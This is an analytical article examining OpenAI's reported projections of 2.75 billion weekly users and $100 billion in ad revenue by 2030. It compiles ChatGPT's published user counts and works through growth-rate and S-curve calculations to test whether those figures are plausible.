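# OpenAI's assumption of 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030 and the ad revenue built on it

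## What OpenAI told investors about users and ad revenue

Most users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, do not pay for it. Until 2026 the company's income came mainly from subscriptions and from fees that businesses and developers pay to use its models. In February 2026 it began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. Two months later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026, rising every year to $100 billion in 2030. OpenAI assumed that its products would reach 2.75 billion weekly users (people who use them at least once in seven days) by 2030, and that it would win a share of an ad market that Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok now dominate.

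| Year | Ad revenue OpenAI projected | Multiple of the year before (calculated) | Revenue added in the year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | – |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 | $8.5 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 | $14 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 | $28 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 | $47 billion |

Ad revenue in 2030 would be 40 times that of 2026, equivalent to constant growth of about 151% a year (the compound annual growth rate). In the projections, the percentage growth slows each year while the dollar increase gets larger, and nearly half of the 2030 figure would be added in the final year. If the business followed the same path one year late, it would bring in $53 billion in 2030.

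### Where the figures come from

OpenAI has not published the projection. Axios attributed it to one source familiar with recent presentations to investors. Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond when the agency asked about the Axios report. The same week, the technology publication The Information published its own report, based on documents. In *OpenAI expects ads to generate ~$2.4B in 2026 revenue*, Sri Muppidi gave projected ad revenue of about $2.4 billion for 2026, nearly $11 billion for 2027 and about $102 billion for 2030, or 36% of all the revenue OpenAI expected that year. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, put total revenue for 2030 at $284 billion, compared with $13 billion in 2025. The two reports are consistent, since $102 billion is 35.9% of $284 billion.

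The two versions differ by 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2030. They may be one forecast rounded in two ways, or two drafts of it, and the gap is too small to matter for most purposes. The Information first described its numbers as internal projections, but a week later it published an analysis that gave the 2026 and 2027 figures as what OpenAI was telling investors. Two outlets have therefore reported the revenue projections, one of them working from documents. Reuters and others repeated the figure of 2.75 billion users from Axios, which relied on a single source.

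In May, when OpenAI opened a self-serve tool for buying ads, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) repeated the $2.5 billion and $100 billion figures, this time as the company's goal. OpenAI may mean them as either a goal or a forecast.

Retellings have also added errors. The newsletter cafetechinenglish, in *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*, gave $2.6 billion for 2026 and applied the 2.75 billion users to ChatGPT alone, whereas Axios had applied that figure to OpenAI's products. The text of Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026) assigned the $11 billion to 2026 instead of 2027. The original Axios and Information reports are a better starting point for testing the projection.

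Three gaps in the public record affect the arithmetic:

- **The path of the user count.** Revenue has a figure for every year, but users have only the one for 2030. OpenAI may have assumed steady percentage growth, or an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows as the count nears a ceiling. Without the yearly figures, outsiders cannot tell in 2027 or 2028 whether the user count is on schedule.
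- **The meaning of "by 2030".** From the April 2026 report to the first day of 2030 is about three and three-quarter years; to the last day it is a year longer. The date also affects revenue per user. A company earns a year's revenue from the users it has throughout that year, so the right count to divide by is the year's average, which will be below 2.75 billion if OpenAI reaches that number only in December.
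- **The products.** ChatGPT is plainly the largest part of "OpenAI's products", but the phrase could take in other apps or the hardware that OpenAI also includes in its forecasts. It is also unclear whether someone who uses two of these products counts once or twice.

### The earlier projection of 2.6 billion

Before the April figure, OpenAI had projected that ChatGPT would have 2.6 billion weekly users in 2030, with 8.5% of them, or about 220 million people, paying for a subscription. The Information reported this projection in November 2025, and Reuters and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* (2025) relayed it. In July 2025, about 35 million people, or roughly 5% of weekly users, were paying, which implies about 700 million weekly users at the time (calculated).

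Within five months, the 2030 user figure rose by 150 million, or about 6%, assuming the two counts cover the same products. The advertising plan seems to have grown much more. In January 2026 Peers wrote in The Information that OpenAI had projected a total of $110 billion through 2030 from people who do not pay, a sum he presumed to include shopping revenue as well as ads. The yearly ad figures in the April projection add up to $191.5 billion, about 74% more, not counting any shopping revenue. The two totals may not cover exactly the same users, but a 6% rise in the 2030 user count cannot explain a difference of that size. Most of the difference probably came from OpenAI expecting more ad revenue per user, unless it also greatly raised its user figures for the years before 2030.

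Some of the 220 million subscribers OpenAI expects in 2030 may see ads, so subtracting them all from 2.6 billion could undercount the audience for ads. The July 2025 count of paying users covered two plans, Plus and Pro, which carry no ads. OpenAI has since added a cheaper paid plan that does carry them.

### Users, run rates and the plans that carry ads

Weekly users, also called weekly active users, are the people or accounts that used a product at least once in a seven-day period. Monthly and daily users are the same count over a month or a day. Someone who opens ChatGPT on only one day in June counts as a monthly user for June, a weekly user for one week and a daily user for that day. A product's monthly count is therefore the largest of the three and its daily count the smallest, so comparing one company's weekly count with another's daily count is misleading. One person can also hold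 several accounts, so a count of accounts may exceed the number of people.

Average revenue per user (ARPU) is a year's revenue divided by a stated count of users. Dividing the same revenue by daily users gives a higher figure than dividing it by monthly users.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its American ad test had passed an annualized run rate of $100 million within six weeks of launch. An annualized run rate is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to twelve months, so the test was taking in a little over $8 million a month. Six weeks at that pace would bring in about $11.5 million (calculated), and the actual sum was probably lower because sales were still climbing. Axios, in its May article, treated the annualized figure as money already received, writing that OpenAI had "banked over $100 million in revenue" from the test after six weeks.

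EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported the latest figure, which OpenAI's finance chief gave after Cyber Monday. The rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period. A $3 billion run rate in early December does not mean that OpenAI has beaten its projection of $2.5 billion for the year, because it sold ads at a far slower pace for most of that year.

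Only two ChatGPT plans carry ads: Free, and Go, the cheapest paid plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have none. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company limited its test to logged-in adults and excluded any account whose holder it predicted to be under 18. It showed no ads in conversations on sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and it let Free users turn ads off in return for fewer daily messages. OpenAI ran ads only in the United States at first and had expanded them to more than 40 countries by the end of August 2026. The ad-eligible users are those who remain after these exclusions. They are fewer than the weekly users, and OpenAI has not published their number.

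### How users and revenue fit together

One identity connects the two halves of the projection:

**ad revenue = users × revenue per user**

Revenue equals users times revenue per user by definition, whichever count of users is chosen, as long as both terms use the same one. The equation is useful because it splits one very large claim into two that outsiders can test separately. The multiple by which revenue grows likewise equals the multiple for users times the multiple for revenue per user.

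OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1 billion in August. Taking 1 billion as the 2026 count, growth to 2.75 billion by 2030 would multiply users by 2.75. For ad revenue to rise 40-fold over the same period, revenue per user would have to multiply by 40 ÷ 2.75, or about 14.5 (calculated). Most of the growth would therefore have to come from earning far more on each user. The forecast, as Shopifreaks summarized it, has revenue per user rising steeply to nearly $60 in 2030.

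Some of that climb needs no improvement in the ads themselves. For much of 2026 most of ChatGPT's weekly users lived in countries where OpenAI showed no ads, so they counted as users and brought in nothing. A finer version of the identity brings this out:

**ad revenue = weekly users × ad-eligible share × revenue per ad-eligible user**

The last term depends on how many ads each person sees and what advertisers pay for them. Ad load is the number of ads a user sees for a given amount of use. CPM is the price of a thousand showings. A user who sees 2,000 ads in a year at a CPM of $10 brings in $20. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also sold ads by the click. For those ads, an analyst has to calculate the CPM afterwards by dividing revenue by the number of showings in thousands.

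### Why investors saw these numbers, and Peers's objection

OpenAI needs very large sums for computing. In February, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, and that it was close to completing the first phase of a funding round likely to exceed $100 billion. Muppidi and Palazzolo, in The Information, put the cost of running and training OpenAI's AI through 2030 at $665 billion. They also reported that OpenAI had raised its revenue outlook for the next five years by about 27% and now expected to burn more than twice as much cash through 2030 as it had previously predicted.

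Advertising helps to fill that gap in the projections because it can earn money from people who use OpenAI's computing power without paying. Axios read the projection as an attempt to persuade investors, including possible backers of a stock market listing, that revenue would grow alongside the spending. In April a listing looked possible before the end of 2026. It has since slipped to 2027, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026). The numbers may still prove accurate, but OpenAI prepared them for people whose money it wanted, so it had good reason to choose the optimistic end of the range it thought defensible.

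Peers went further in his April column, advising OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range revenue forecasts and asking how anyone could take seriously figures that reach as far as 2030. He noted that the investor Jim Chanos, a well-known skeptic, had suggested in February that the company's projections were perhaps "just guesses". Peers thought even the 2026 figure was ambitious for a company that had started testing ads only that February, and the figures for 2027 and 2030 more so. In January he had already argued that ad businesses take a long time to build, citing Netflix, which introduced ads in late 2022. The research firm eMarketer expected those ads to bring in only $3.26 billion in the United States in 2026. According to cafetechinenglish, Google took 15 years to reach $100 billion in yearly ad revenue and Meta took 14, while OpenAI plans to do so in less than five.

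OpenAI's recent results partly support Peers's objection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the company's revenue across all its businesses was running nearly 20% below its internal projections for the quarter. If OpenAI can miss by that much over a few months, its figure for four years ahead needs a very wide margin of error. Revenue could also exceed the forecast, because OpenAI is growing quickly. An annualized $50 billion is almost four times what it earned in all of 2025. Peers's objection is a good reason not to treat $100 billion as a prediction, but it doesn't settle whether the number of users and the revenue per user behind that figure are plausible.

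## How many people use ChatGPT each week

OpenAI's latest count of ChatGPT's weekly users is more than 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million who pay. The company gave both figures at a press briefing around the start of December 2026, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, the Chinese technology site DoNews' summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI releases round numbers at irregular intervals, often alongside other news, and its executives mention others in interviews, so anyone who wants to see how the audience has grown has to compile the figures.

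Tracking these figures is mostly record-keeping. Each entry needs the date of the statement, the number with any qualifier such as "about" or "more than", the period it covers (a week, a month, or none given), and who said it and where. OpenAI's own page or the original interview is a better source than a news story about it, because reporters often change small words that affect the meaning.

OpenAI's recap of its developer conference, *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, 2026, invited developers to launch their products to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". "Collective" could mean ChatGPT's users or the users of all OpenAI products. A Russian news agency's report, ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), attributed all 1.2 billion to ChatGPT. On a Chinese portal, 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) put ChatGPT's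 count at "more than" 1.2 billion. It also reported over 35 million weekly users for two work products, Codex (a coding tool) and ChatGPT Work. Speakers at the event may have attributed the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT, but the written recap doesn't make this clear.

*OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million by October and more than 900 million in February 2026. The October figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025), citing OpenAI's usage study, also reports that the count passed 400 million in early 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which accompanied that study, gives 700 million for the middle of the year. *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (eWeek, 2026) gives "around"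 900 million for February 2026, where other outlets give "more than" 900 million, and adds that OpenAI had over 50 million consumer subscribers.

The two remaining statements come from a blog post and an interview. Agence France-Presse (AFP) quoted the July 31 post in a story that CTV News carried. The interview was with Adam Fry, who leads consumer product for ChatGPT, and the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published it in early November. Schwartz (2026) quoted the relevant passage in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*.

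| Date | Count | Wording | Who said it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | "about 400 million weekly users" | The Next Web; consistent with OpenAI's usage study |
| July 2025 | 700 million | "700 million weekly active users" | OpenAI, on its own site in September |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 800 million weekly users (paraphrase) | Sam Altman, reported by The Next Web |
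| February 27, 2026 | 900 million | "around 900 million weekly active users" | OpenAI blog post, summarized by eWeek |
| Spring 2026 | 905–920 million | No single statement | Reported range |
| July 31, 2026 | 1 billion | "more than one billion active users" | OpenAI blog post, quoted by AFP in CTV News |
| August 31, 2026 | 1 billion | More than 1 billion weekly users (paraphrase) | OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* |
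| September 29, 2026 | 1.2 billion | "our collective 1.2B weekly users" | OpenAI, on its own site |
| Early November 2026 | 1.2 billion | "from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months" | Adam Fry, interview with Kantrowitz, quoted by Schwartz |
| Early December 2026 | 1.2 billion | More than 1.2 billion weekly, more than 100 million paying (paraphrase) | OpenAI press briefing, Bloomberg via DoNews |

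The widely read figure of about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users does not belong in the table. The newsletter Big Technology published it in spring 2025, crediting a remark Altman had made in a TED interview, but OpenAI's own count that July was 700 million. The earlier figure was either too high or measured something else, and including it would make it look as if ChatGPT lost 100 million users between spring and July.

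The February and December counts of paying users may not be comparable. February's 50 million were consumer subscribers, and DoNews notes that OpenAI counted another 9 million paying business users separately. If the December figure includes both groups, the number of paying users rose by about 70% (calculated) rather than doubling. Either way, more than 8% of weekly users now pay, close to the 8.5% that OpenAI had earlier projected for 2030.

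### The missed target of 1 billion

OpenAI had planned to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It missed that goal, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and about 900 million at the end of February 2026, so OpenAI was between 100 million and 200 million users short at the deadline (calculated).

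By late July 2026, ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported this on July 30, citing internal company data, and gave the same original deadline, the end of 2025. The Information had reported the day before that OpenAI would reach the milestone seven months late. AFP reported that the company had expected to reach it "earlier this year", meaning 2026, but the other reports agree on the 2025 date. The delay was seven months if counted to the July 31 post, which did not say "weekly", or eight months if counted to the August 31 statement, which did.

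PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* summarized the reasons The Information gave. Growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after users reacted badly to GPT-5, released that August, and competition increased, especially from Google's Gemini. The Next Web also listed cheaper Chinese models as competitors. The Journal also mentioned Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, but connected them to missed sales targets. Those gains explain less about the number of weekly users, most of whom don't pay.

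None of these reports separates the effect of GPT-5 from that of competition, and some of the weakness began earlier than either explanation implies. Orland pointed out in September 2025 that long-standing users had been sending about the same number of messages per day since June, two months before GPT-5 came out. All of the growth in use over that period came from people who had signed up since April. These figures measure messages rather than weekly users, so they don't show when growth in weekly users slowed, but they do suggest that ChatGPT already depended on a steady supply of new users.

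Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users slowed from about 50 million a month between February and October 2025 to a little over 20 million a month from then until late February 2026 (calculated from the rounded counts). If the range reported for spring 2026 is right, growth was slower still at about the time OpenAI was telling investors to expect 2.75 billion. OpenAI had still not reached a count it had expected to pass at the end of 2025. Missing a near-term target by seven months shows that OpenAI's internal forecasts of its audience can be too high, though a miss of that size is not disastrous.

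### The jump to 1.2 billion

Fry then said, in the interview that Schwartz quoted, that ChatGPT had gained about 100 million users in one 30-day period and another 100 million in the next. No other stretch in the series comes near that pace. The two periods fit August and September much better than September and October, even though Kantrowitz published the interview in early November. OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion users on September 29, exactly 60 days after the July 31 post.

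Dating Fry's 200 million to September and October would imply that ChatGPT was still gaining 100 million users a month when the interview appeared. The published counts do not support that. OpenAI gave the same rounded figure in late September, early November and early December. If it rounds down to the nearest 100 million, ChatGPT could have gained almost 100 million users or none over those two months.

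The size of the jump is also uncertain. ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users before it, according to the late July reports. The new total could be from 1.15 billion, if OpenAI rounded to the nearest 100 million, to just under 1.3 billion, if it rounded down. The increase was therefore between about 150 million and 300 million (calculated).

Neither Fry, in the passages Schwartz quoted, nor OpenAI's conference page gave a reason for it. Fry did explain why people search more with ChatGPT, saying that they now ask about a wider range of subjects, including health and finance. That would account for more searches per person, and only indirectly for more people. Several other explanations are possible:

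- **The school year.** Young adults are a large part of the audience. Orland reported that 46% of the users in OpenAI's study who had given their age were between 18 and 25. Many students return to class in August and September. But they also did so in 2025, when growth slowed, so the calendar alone is a poor explanation.
- **New products.** OpenAI may have started adding users of Codex and ChatGPT Work to the total. Even if none of those 35 million people also used ChatGPT, they would supply only about a sixth of the 200 million (calculated). AFP wrote that the July figure already included them, in which case they supply only whatever they gained after July.
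- **A change in counting.** OpenAI could have begun to include visitors who use ChatGPT without signing in, or changed how it counts them. This could produce a jump of almost any size, but there is no evidence that it happened in August or September.
- **A better product.** OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in early July. The timing fits, though no published data connects the new users to them.

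Until OpenAI explains the jump, it is safer to accept the new level than to project the pace forward.

### What OpenAI counts as a user

OpenAI has published a definition of an active user, though not one written for its headline numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published in June, charted monthly growth by region and counted people as active if they had sent at least one message in the week before the month began. Opening the app without sending a message didn't count. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works in ChatGPT all week, although an advertiser could show the second person far more ads.

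Those charts cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. They leave out users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. OpenAI has not said whether the same exclusions apply to the 1.2 billion figure. If that figure includes teenagers and business accounts, it includes people OpenAI does not show ads to.

The figure also counts accounts and browsers rather than people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in a footnote, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* described it in December 2026 after social media posts revived the subject. OpenAI identifies signed-in users by their login and signed-out visitors by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. A person with a work account and a personal account can count twice. So can someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in on both a phone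 and a laptop, or who deletes the cookie and comes back. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its total could exceed the number of people. The total could also be too low, since a family sharing one login counts once.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 1.2 billion users are duplicates. If a tenth were, for example, ChatGPT would have 1.08 billion distinct users. Duplicates have little effect on growth estimates as long as their share stays constant, because the share cancels out when an analyst divides one count by another. They matter more when an analyst compares the count with a population, which includes each person only once.

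According to Radar Digital, the study distinguishes signed-in users from all active users, and the total that passed 700 million at the end of July 2025 includes signed-out users. It is unclear when OpenAI began to include them in the numbers it announces. If it did so partway through the series, some of the apparent growth comes from the change in definition. The distinction also affects revenue, because OpenAI limited its ad test to logged-in users.

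The study's findings on what people do with ChatGPT do not describe everyone in its count of 700 million users. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, says the message data excludes business and education accounts, people under 18, and anyone logged out.

Which products count makes less difference for now. The 35 million users of Codex and ChatGPT Work equal about 3% of 1.2 billion, and many of them probably use ChatGPT anyway. This could matter more by 2030, because the 2.75 billion figure covers OpenAI's products as a group.

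### Checking the count from outside

OpenAI may soon have less reason to announce user counts, so independent measurement may become more important. Radar Digital cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees to prioritize a financial measure based on the present value of future revenue, which makes the number of active users less central.

The best-known outside estimate comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates mobile app use. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's monthly app users at 1 billion in May 2026, 62% more than a year earlier, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* (2026). That implies about 617 million in May 2025 (calculated).

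Firms like Sensor Tower generally observe a sample of phones and scale the results up to the whole market. They don't depend on what OpenAI chooses to announce, and they can apply one method to many apps month after month. But Sensor Tower's figure leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT only in a web browser. A phone panel can't link a phone to its owner's laptop, and it typically counts people who open the app, whereas OpenAI's published definition requires them to send a message. Estimates are also less reliable in countries where the sample is small.

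Sensor Tower's figure covers a month of app use, while OpenAI's covers a week of use across app and web. OpenAI's weekly count for the spring was about 905 million to 920 million. The two figures are compatible, because if the app alone had 1 billion monthly users, ChatGPT's total monthly audience was at least that large and could easily include 900 million weekly users. If Sensor Tower had found 500 million, OpenAI's count would have looked doubtful, because it would have required some 400 million people who used only the website.

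Sensor Tower's estimate is a weak test of OpenAI's weekly number because it counts monthly users. An app with 1 billion monthly users could have 900 million weekly users or 600 million, depending on how often people come back. The estimate makes a gross exaggeration by OpenAI unlikely, but it doesn't confirm the weekly number.

### Common errors in reading the counts

Sensor Tower's estimate is also the easiest figure to mistake for a weekly count. In an article about ChatGPT's approach to 1 billion weekly users, PYMNTS wrote that it "reached 1 billion global monthly active app users in May", without saying that this was an estimate. The same article gives Gemini's audience as 950 million monthly users. A reader could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in May and that Gemini had almost caught up. Adding the May figure to the weekly series would date the milestone about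 two months too early and falsely show no growth in late spring and early summer. The Next Web also mentioned the monthly billion, but dated it to June and did not say that it covered only app users or who had measured it.

Comparisons with older companies also mix weekly and monthly counts. The AFP story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billion in October 2012, so eight and a half is correct. Facebook's billion was a monthly count, and a weekly billion is harder to reach, so the comparison understates how fast ChatGPT grew.

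The July 31 announcement is the main case of reading "active" as "weekly". OpenAI's post gave no period, but 新浪网 later treated its figure as a count of weekly users when it compared the 1.2 billion with July's figure. That reading is probably correct, since internal data showed nearly a billion weekly users two days before the announcement, but it is an inference, so the table should keep OpenAI's word, "active". The Japanese version of OpenAI's conference page, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), drops "weekly" when it offers developers a total of 1.2 billion users. On its own, that figure could mean monthly users or everyone who has ever opened an account.

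Rounded milestones can mislead because they look like measurements taken on the day of the announcement. "More than 900 million" on February 27 means that ChatGPT had passed 900 million by then, perhaps weeks before. Headlines can also be early. The Next Web reported in a headline that OpenAI had hit its goal, but the first sentence of the story said it was about to. One precaution is to record each count as a range, such as 1.2 billion to 1.3 billion for "more than 1.2 billion", and run any calculation with both ends. Which end is used makes little difference to growth over a year or more, but over two months, as in the autumn of 2026, it can determine whether ChatGPT appears to be growing quickly or not at all.

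## How fast the user count must grow to reach 2.75 billion

To go from 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026 to 2.75 billion at the end of 2030, OpenAI needs growth of about 22% a year, or roughly 31 million more weekly users every month for 50 months. ChatGPT gained almost exactly that many a month on average over the previous 13 months, but that average combines several months of about 20 million with a short burst of about 100 million a month. The 100 million figure comes from OpenAI's Adam Fry, in the interview that Schwartz quoted. The other rates, and the growth rates and future counts that follow, are calculated from OpenAI's rounded counts.

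### The growth rate from two starting points

The compound annual growth rate comes from three numbers: the starting count, the final count and the years between them.

**annual growth rate = (final count ÷ starting count)^(1 ÷ years) − 1**

ChatGPT's weekly user count would have to grow 26% a year to reach 2.75 billion by the end of 2030. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users on February 27, 2026, so the count would have to grow 3.06-fold in 4.84 years. The annual growth factor is 3.06^(1/4.84), or 1.26.

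The later starting point is Fry's figure of 1.2 billion users, which the research firm Sacra dates to November 2, 2026. To reach 2.75 billion by the end of 2030, 4.16 years later, the count must multiply by 2.29. That requires growth of 22% a year (2.29^(1/4.16) = 1.22).

The February figure is closer to what OpenAI knew when it made the projection, while the November figure shows how much growth remains. If ChatGPT had grown at a steady 26% a year from February, it would have had about 1.05 billion weekly users in early November. It had about 150 million more, so the growth rate it needs from there to reach 2.75 billion is below 26%.

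Axios gave no month for the target, so the table includes several deadlines. Mid-2030 is reasonable if 2.75 billion is the average for the year.

| Starting count | Deadline | Growth needed per year (calculated) | Users to add per month (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million, February 27, 2026 | End of 2030 | 26% | 32 million |
| 900 million, February 27, 2026 | Start of 2030 | 34% | 40 million |
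| 1.2 billion, November 2, 2026 | End of 2030 | 22% | 31 million |
| 1.2 billion, November 2, 2026 | Middle of 2030 | 25% | 35 million |
| 1.2 billion, November 2, 2026 | Start of 2030 | 30% | 41 million |

Moving the deadline from the end of 2030 to the start raises the required growth rate by 8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the starting count matters less. The rate is 21.5% a year if measured from September 29, when OpenAI first gave the figure of 1.2 billion, and 22.5% if measured from the latest briefing, which 新浪网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026) dates to December 2. If ChatGPT had close to 1.3 billion users in November, the rate falls to just under 20%.

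One common mistake in this calculation is to divide the total growth by the number of years. Going from 1.2 billion to 2.75 billion users is an increase of 129%, and 129 divided by 4.16 is 31% a year. That rate is too high because each year's growth builds on the growth before it. At 31% a year, 1.2 billion users would grow to about 3.7 billion by the end of 2030.

The other mistake is to subtract 2026 from 2030 and use four years. Starting from the February count, that gives a growth rate of 32% a year instead of 26%. Four years would be correct only if the deadline were February 2030.

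### How the required pace compares with past growth

| Period | Users added | Added per month (calculated) | Annualized growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 500 million | 42 million | 125% |
| February 27 to July 31, 2026 | 100 million | 20 million | 28% |
| July 31 to September 29, 2026 | 200 million | 101 million | 203% |
| July 31 to November 2, 2026 | 200 million | 65 million | 103% |
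| October 2025 to November 2026 | 400 million | 31 million | 45% |
| **Needed from November 2026 to the end of 2030** | **1,550 million** | **31 million** | **22%** |

The third and fourth rows describe the same burst of growth with different end dates, and September 29 is the better one. The start date is also uncertain, because The News in Data found reports that put the first billion weekly users anywhere from August 6 to the middle of the month. Counting from mid-August would raise the pace to about 135 million a month. The burst did not last, since OpenAI was still reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in early December.

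Reaching the target requires adding 31 million users a month, which is about one and a half times the pace of the slow months in 2026 and less than a third of the pace of the burst. The target can look out of reach or easy, depending on which months are used to project growth. If ChatGPT kept adding 20 million users a month, it would have about 2.2 billion at the end of 2030. If it added 42 million a month, as it did in the year to February 2026, it would have 3.3 billion.

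A longer period is a fairer basis because it includes both fast and slow months. From October 2025 to November 2026, the user count grew by an average of 31 million a month. At that rate, it would reach 2.74 billion at the end of 2030, almost exactly the target. But half of the gain in those 13 months came in the burst, which OpenAI has not explained. If the period ends on July 31 instead, the average drops to about 20 million a month. And if rounding left each announced count up to 100 million too low, the 13-month average could be anywhere from 23 million to 38 million a month.

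The slow months of 2026 could look fast enough when judged by percentage growth, but a third too slow when judged by monthly gains. Their pace corresponds to growth of 28% a year, well above the 22% needed to reach 2.75 billion by the end of 2030 and slightly below the 30% needed to reach it by the start of that year. The two measures disagree because the same percentage of a larger audience is more people. At a steady 22% a year, ChatGPT would add about 22 million users a month in the first year and about 41 million a month in 2030.

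Past percentages are a poor guide because ChatGPT's percentage growth has fallen as its audience has grown. The News in Data puts it at 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch in November 2022. The count then grew by about 200% a year until February 2025, by 125% over the next year, and at an annualized rate of about 53% from February to early November 2026, even with the burst. OpenAI can hit the target with much slower growth than any of these, but the growth rate would have to stop falling at around 22% a year and stay there for four years, or start higher and slow down later.

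The target is also demanding by the standards of earlier services. ChatGPT will be 97 months old at the end of 2030, slightly younger than Facebook was when it reached one billion monthly users.

### Three ways to extend the series

The simplest projection adds the same number of users every month. It suits a service that grows steadily for reasons unrelated to its size, such as opening in one country after another. It also limits the influence of early growth, when a small starting count makes percentages very large. ChatGPT's record only weakly supports this projection, since monthly gains have ranged from about 20 million to more than 100 million. The projected user count also has no upper limit, although over four years that matters less than it does with constant percentage growth.

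A constant growth rate makes sense when users bring in other users. If every ten users persuade two more people to join each year, the audience grows by 20% a year at any size. This is plausible for a new product that people hear about from friends and colleagues, but becomes less plausible as more of those friends and colleagues already use it. If the 45% annual growth from October 2025 to November 2026 continued, there would be 5.7 billion weekly users at the end of 2030, more than twice OpenAI's assumption.

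An S-curve accounts for both the early stage, when users recruit others, and the later stage, when few people are left to recruit. The number of people is finite, so the user count must have a limit, which supports using this curve. That limit can be far lower than the number of people online. Twitter's reported monthly users peaked at around 336 million in early 2018, according to The News in Data.

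An S-curve forecast depends heavily on the ceiling the forecaster chooses, and a company can raise its ceiling by entering new countries or launching new products. The usual formula, the logistic curve, also assumes that growth is fastest at exactly half the ceiling and that the slowdown mirrors the speedup, but real products don't have to grow that way.

### A worked S-curve

The logistic formula is:

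**users = ceiling ÷ (1 + A × e^(−r × time))**

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), *r* sets how fast the curve rises, and *A* sets how far below the ceiling it starts. The calculation is easier to do by hand using the ratio of current users to people still to join (the ceiling minus current users). On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor over equal periods of time.

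Take a ceiling of 3 billion, with 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in November 2026:

1. In October 2025 the ratio is 800 ÷ 2,200, or 0.364.
2. In November 2026 it is 1,200 ÷ 1,800, or 0.667. It has multiplied by 1.83 in 13 months.
3. The end of 2030 is 50 months later, which is 3.85 periods of 13 months. Over that time the ratio multiplies by 1.83 to the power of 3.85, or about 10.3.
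4. The ratio at the end of 2030 is therefore 0.667 × 10.3, or 6.86.
5. To turn the ratio back into users, divide it by itself plus one and multiply by the ceiling: 3 billion × 6.86 ÷ 7.86 is 2.62 billion.

The same steps with other ceilings give these results:

| Assumed ceiling | Ratio, October 2025 | Ratio, November 2026 | Ratio, end of 2030 | Weekly users, end of 2030 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
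| 2 billion | 0.667 | 1.50 | 33.9 | 1.94 billion |
| 3 billion | 0.364 | 0.667 | 6.86 | 2.62 billion |
| 3.25 billion | 0.327 | 0.585 | 5.53 | 2.75 billion |
| 4 billion | 0.250 | 0.429 | 3.41 | 3.09 billion |

On these assumptions, ChatGPT reaches 2.75 billion weekly users on time only if its ceiling is about 3.25 billion or higher. With a ceiling of 3 billion, it gets there in the autumn of 2031, and with a ceiling of 2 billion it never does. To get there by the start of 2030, it would need a ceiling of about 4.2 billion.

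### Why two counts cannot reveal the ceiling

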